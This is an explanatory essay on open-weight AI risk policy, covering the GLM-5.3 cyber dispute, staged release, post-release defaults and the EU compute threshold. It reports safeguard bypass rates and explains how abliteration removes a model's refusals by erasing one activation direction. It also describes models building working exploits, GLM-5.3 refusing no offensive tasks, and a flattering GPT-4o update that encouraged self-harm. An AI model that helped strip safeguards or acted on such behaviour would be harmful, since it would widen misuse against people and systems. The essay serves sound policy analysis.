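Kimi K3 set off a political argument because it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Companies responded with the July letter mentioned earlier, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

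The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They add that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They accept that the original developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. In their view, closed models can also be breached or fail without outsiders noticing, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

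Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He instead called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The testing would have to include China to be effective, which he thinks may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which companies train their models on a rival's outputs.

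The signatories and Amodei use different examples to argue about who benefits from openness. The letter emphasises cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it with a software update. Amodei emphasises biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Both could be right about their own example, which is a reason to assess each dangerous ability separately.

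Both camps also have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. On the other side, Nvidia sells processors that run open models. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that "free AI should be great for chips" (Franco, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI*).

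The two sides agree more about testing than their argument over a ban suggests. Huang later wrote that both open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*. Neither Amodei's post nor the letter specifies what test result should stop a release.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

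Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under the permissive MIT licence. Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai argued open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

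Anthropic published its criticism in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could also benefit.

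*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. It also describes a test in which researchers gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40.

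Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside results carry more weight. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios in a separate, non-identical assessment. The US government estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

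Anthropic's researchers also used abliteration, the most common way to remove a model's refusals, on GLM-5.3. It relies on a 2024 finding that refusal in a language model depends largely on a single direction in its activations. Software finds this direction much as it finds persona vectors, by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. It then changes the weights so that the layers can no longer add anything along that direction. If a layer's output were two numbers and the second were the refusal direction, (3, 5) would become (3, 0). The altered GLM-5.3 refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks.

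This result makes the 64 to 100% figure less important to the release decision. Stronger refusals would have hindered people who use Z.ai's own service or lack the skill to alter the weights, but they would hardly have hindered a capable attacker, who can alter the model or download an altered copy. CBS News reported that, according to Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard tests AI security, every open-weight model has an abliterated version. The main issue is therefore whether Z.ai should have published a model with these hacking abilities at all.

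### Staged release

Many experts favour releasing a model in stages as a compromise, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Access starts closed and widens as evidence of safety accumulates. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that partial access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it still can.

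Thinking Machines proposes first giving defenders early access to the model as a hosted service, so they can find weaknesses and repair their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's machines to build tools that detect or block attacks. This access also makes more misuse possible, but the provider can monitor customers and cut them off. Vetted safety researchers would examine the model's internals, and the public would get monitored access. Publishing the weights may come last, but the company doesn't treat it as automatic.

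Trusted users with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic had expected models this capable to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, Franco reports. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on ExploitBench.

A stage of a week or two gives defenders much less time. Z.ai allowed two weeks for GLM-5.3, and Thinking Machines planned one week between offering Inkling 2 Small through Tinker and publishing its weights. This may be enough to find an unexpected danger in the model, but an organisation that learns of a flaw in that time may need longer to repair all its systems. However, Thinking Machines warns that if stages move too slowly, what defenders learn will no longer be relevant. Users who want to own their model can also only use it as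 a service until the weights are published.

A quiet trial period of monitored access is weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe, because attackers who intend to remove the safeguards have little reason to reveal themselves when they can wait for the weights. A developer therefore still needs to test an adapted model. Thinking Machines hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready.

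### Defaults after release

Once the weights are public, the intended behaviour lasts wherever people don't change it. Someone who downloads a model to summarise invoices gains nothing by removing its refusals or changing its opinions. When a company runs an open model for customers and keeps the original weights, all its customers get the intended behaviour. The company can also add filters. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai built systems for GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These systems protect only people who use a service that runs them.

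It is hard to say how often adapted models keep the original's behaviour. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted altered models on Hugging Face, and they made up only about 1.7% of those it examined, which suggests deliberate removal of safety behaviour is uncommon. But one popular altered model may have more users than thousands of ordinary ones. The count also leaves out accidental changes, such as those Bach and colleagues caused with harmless training data. Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle to track open models because their use is spread out. One such model, gpt-oss-120b, had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

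People are most likely to remove behaviour that they notice and dislike. Refusals interrupt a user's work, so thousands of people have removed them. A political slant is easier to miss. For example, some of R1's answers about Taiwan remained after Perplexity retrained the model. Subtle behaviour may therefore outlast refusals even when it is no harder to change.

Unwanted defaults persist in the same way. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and it sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version, which corrected the problem for everyone using its service. If gpt-oss had the same flaw, OpenAI could publish a better version, but people who had downloaded the faulty one would keep it until they chose to replace it.

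Licences mainly affect organisations with something to lose, such as a bank that may follow a developer's usage policy because it fears a lawsuit. An anonymous attacker has little reason to comply. The MIT licence on GLM-5.3 doesn't restrict behaviour, since it lets anyone modify and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. Even with a stricter licence, responsibility can be hard to establish because, as Casper and colleagues point out, an open model may pass through several rounds of modification in different countries before it causes harm.

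Defaults reduce harm most when it arises from use by many ordinary people, such as those who ask a chatbot for advice when distressed. They reduce it much less when a few people can cause most of it. For example, Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This could happen even if the great majority of copies kept their intended behaviour.

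### The European one-third rule

Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is training that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. A provider's duties include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data, but for someone who modifies a model, the duties cover only the modification.

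The table compares several changes described earlier with the one-third threshold. The first, second and fourth rows assume an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The third row uses the model from *Deep Ignorance*.

| Change | Share of the original training computing |
|---|---|
| Removing refusals with 500 training steps | 0.00005% |
| Teaching a small library | 0.006% |
| Restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out | 0.055% |
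| Training on a trillion tokens of synthetic Wikipedia text | 7% |
| Turning Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 | about 300% |

Cursor's project used about nine times as much compute as the threshold. Removing refusals with 500 training steps used about one 600,000th of the threshold, and abliteration needs no training. The threshold therefore covers a company that used a lot of compute to make a model better at programming, but not someone who removes a model's refusals. Restoring dangerous knowledge that a developer carefully filtered out could also take only one 600th of the threshold.

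The amount of computing used to change a model mostly indicates how much the model has learned, but a change that exposes an existing ability can be far more dangerous than one that adds a new skill. There is still a reasonable case for the rule, because computing is easier to measure than behaviour, and a high threshold spares thousands of small companies from paperwork when they teach a model their house style. A large training run also usually adds new data, which a provider's documentation should cover.

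A rule based on behaviour would require someone to test each altered model, which could easily cost more than altering it. It would also be hard to enforce against people who publish under false names. Under the computing rule, the original developer remains the provider of a model after someone else removes its refusals, even though the developer no longer controls that copy.
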